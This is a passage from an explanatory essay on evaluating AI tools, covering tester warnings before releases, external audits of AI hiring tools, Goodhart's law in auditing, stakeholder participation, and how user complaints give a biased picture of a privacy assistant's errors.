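Thomas and Uminsky also recommend combining numbers with qualitative accounts, because nobody can know in advance everything that needs measuring. The GPT-4o testers had noticed something that the numbers did not show. Their warning would have protected users only if it could block the release, and OpenAI has since promised to let such warnings do so.

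One well-known success doesn't show how reliable such warnings are. A company could find out by recording its testers' concerns about every update before the testers see the other results, and later counting how many proved right. If testers object to ten updates and only one turns out to be harmful, the company will know that heeding them means delaying nine harmless updates to stop one harmful one, and it may still think that worthwhile.

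An outside auditor can find faults that a developer doesn't want to look for. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction* reports an audit of two AI hiring tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, that claim to infer job applicants' personalities. The auditors checked whether the tools gave stable results, which they could do without knowing anyone's true personality. A tool that gives the same person very different scores can't be measuring a lasting trait. Both tools failed on important kinds of stability, so the auditors concluded that neither was a valid personality test.

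This shows that an audit can detect a serious fault, but not that audits lead to better tools. Auditors often rely on metrics too, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* warns that Goodhart's law also applies to these. A developer who knows exactly which checks an auditor will run can prepare for those checks alone. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare* reviewed 66 studies and found that about a quarter dealt with audits and 30% with continuous monitoring, which shows how much attention the two methods get but not how well they work.

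Thomas and Uminsky's third recommendation is to involve the people a tool affects, starting when developers choose the measures. Someone hiding from a violent former partner could tell the makers of a privacy assistant how much worse a leaked location is for them than an unnecessary denial. But *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* reports criticism that participation becomes tokenistic when organisers focus on counting it. A company could hold 20 consultations without changing anything. Thomas and Uminsky use case studies to argue for participation, but do not test whether it improves results for users.

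### Complaints and monitoring after release

Monitoring after release let OpenAI recognise the fault in GPT-4o within two days, because the fault was obvious and hundreds of millions of people were using the model. A less visible fault, or one that affects few people, could last much longer.

Complaints are a biased sample of a tool's errors. Suppose a privacy assistant makes 60 wrong approvals and 40 wrong denials in every 1,000 decisions. Users notice and report 80% of the wrong denials, because an app stops working, but only 5% of the wrong approvals. The company receives 32 complaints about denials and three about approvals. If the company tries to reduce complaints, it will make the assistant more permissive, although wrong approvals are already more common and usually do more harm.

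A random sample of decisions that users reconsider doesn't have this bias. In a sample of 200, the company can expect to find about 12 wrong approvals and 8 wrong denials.
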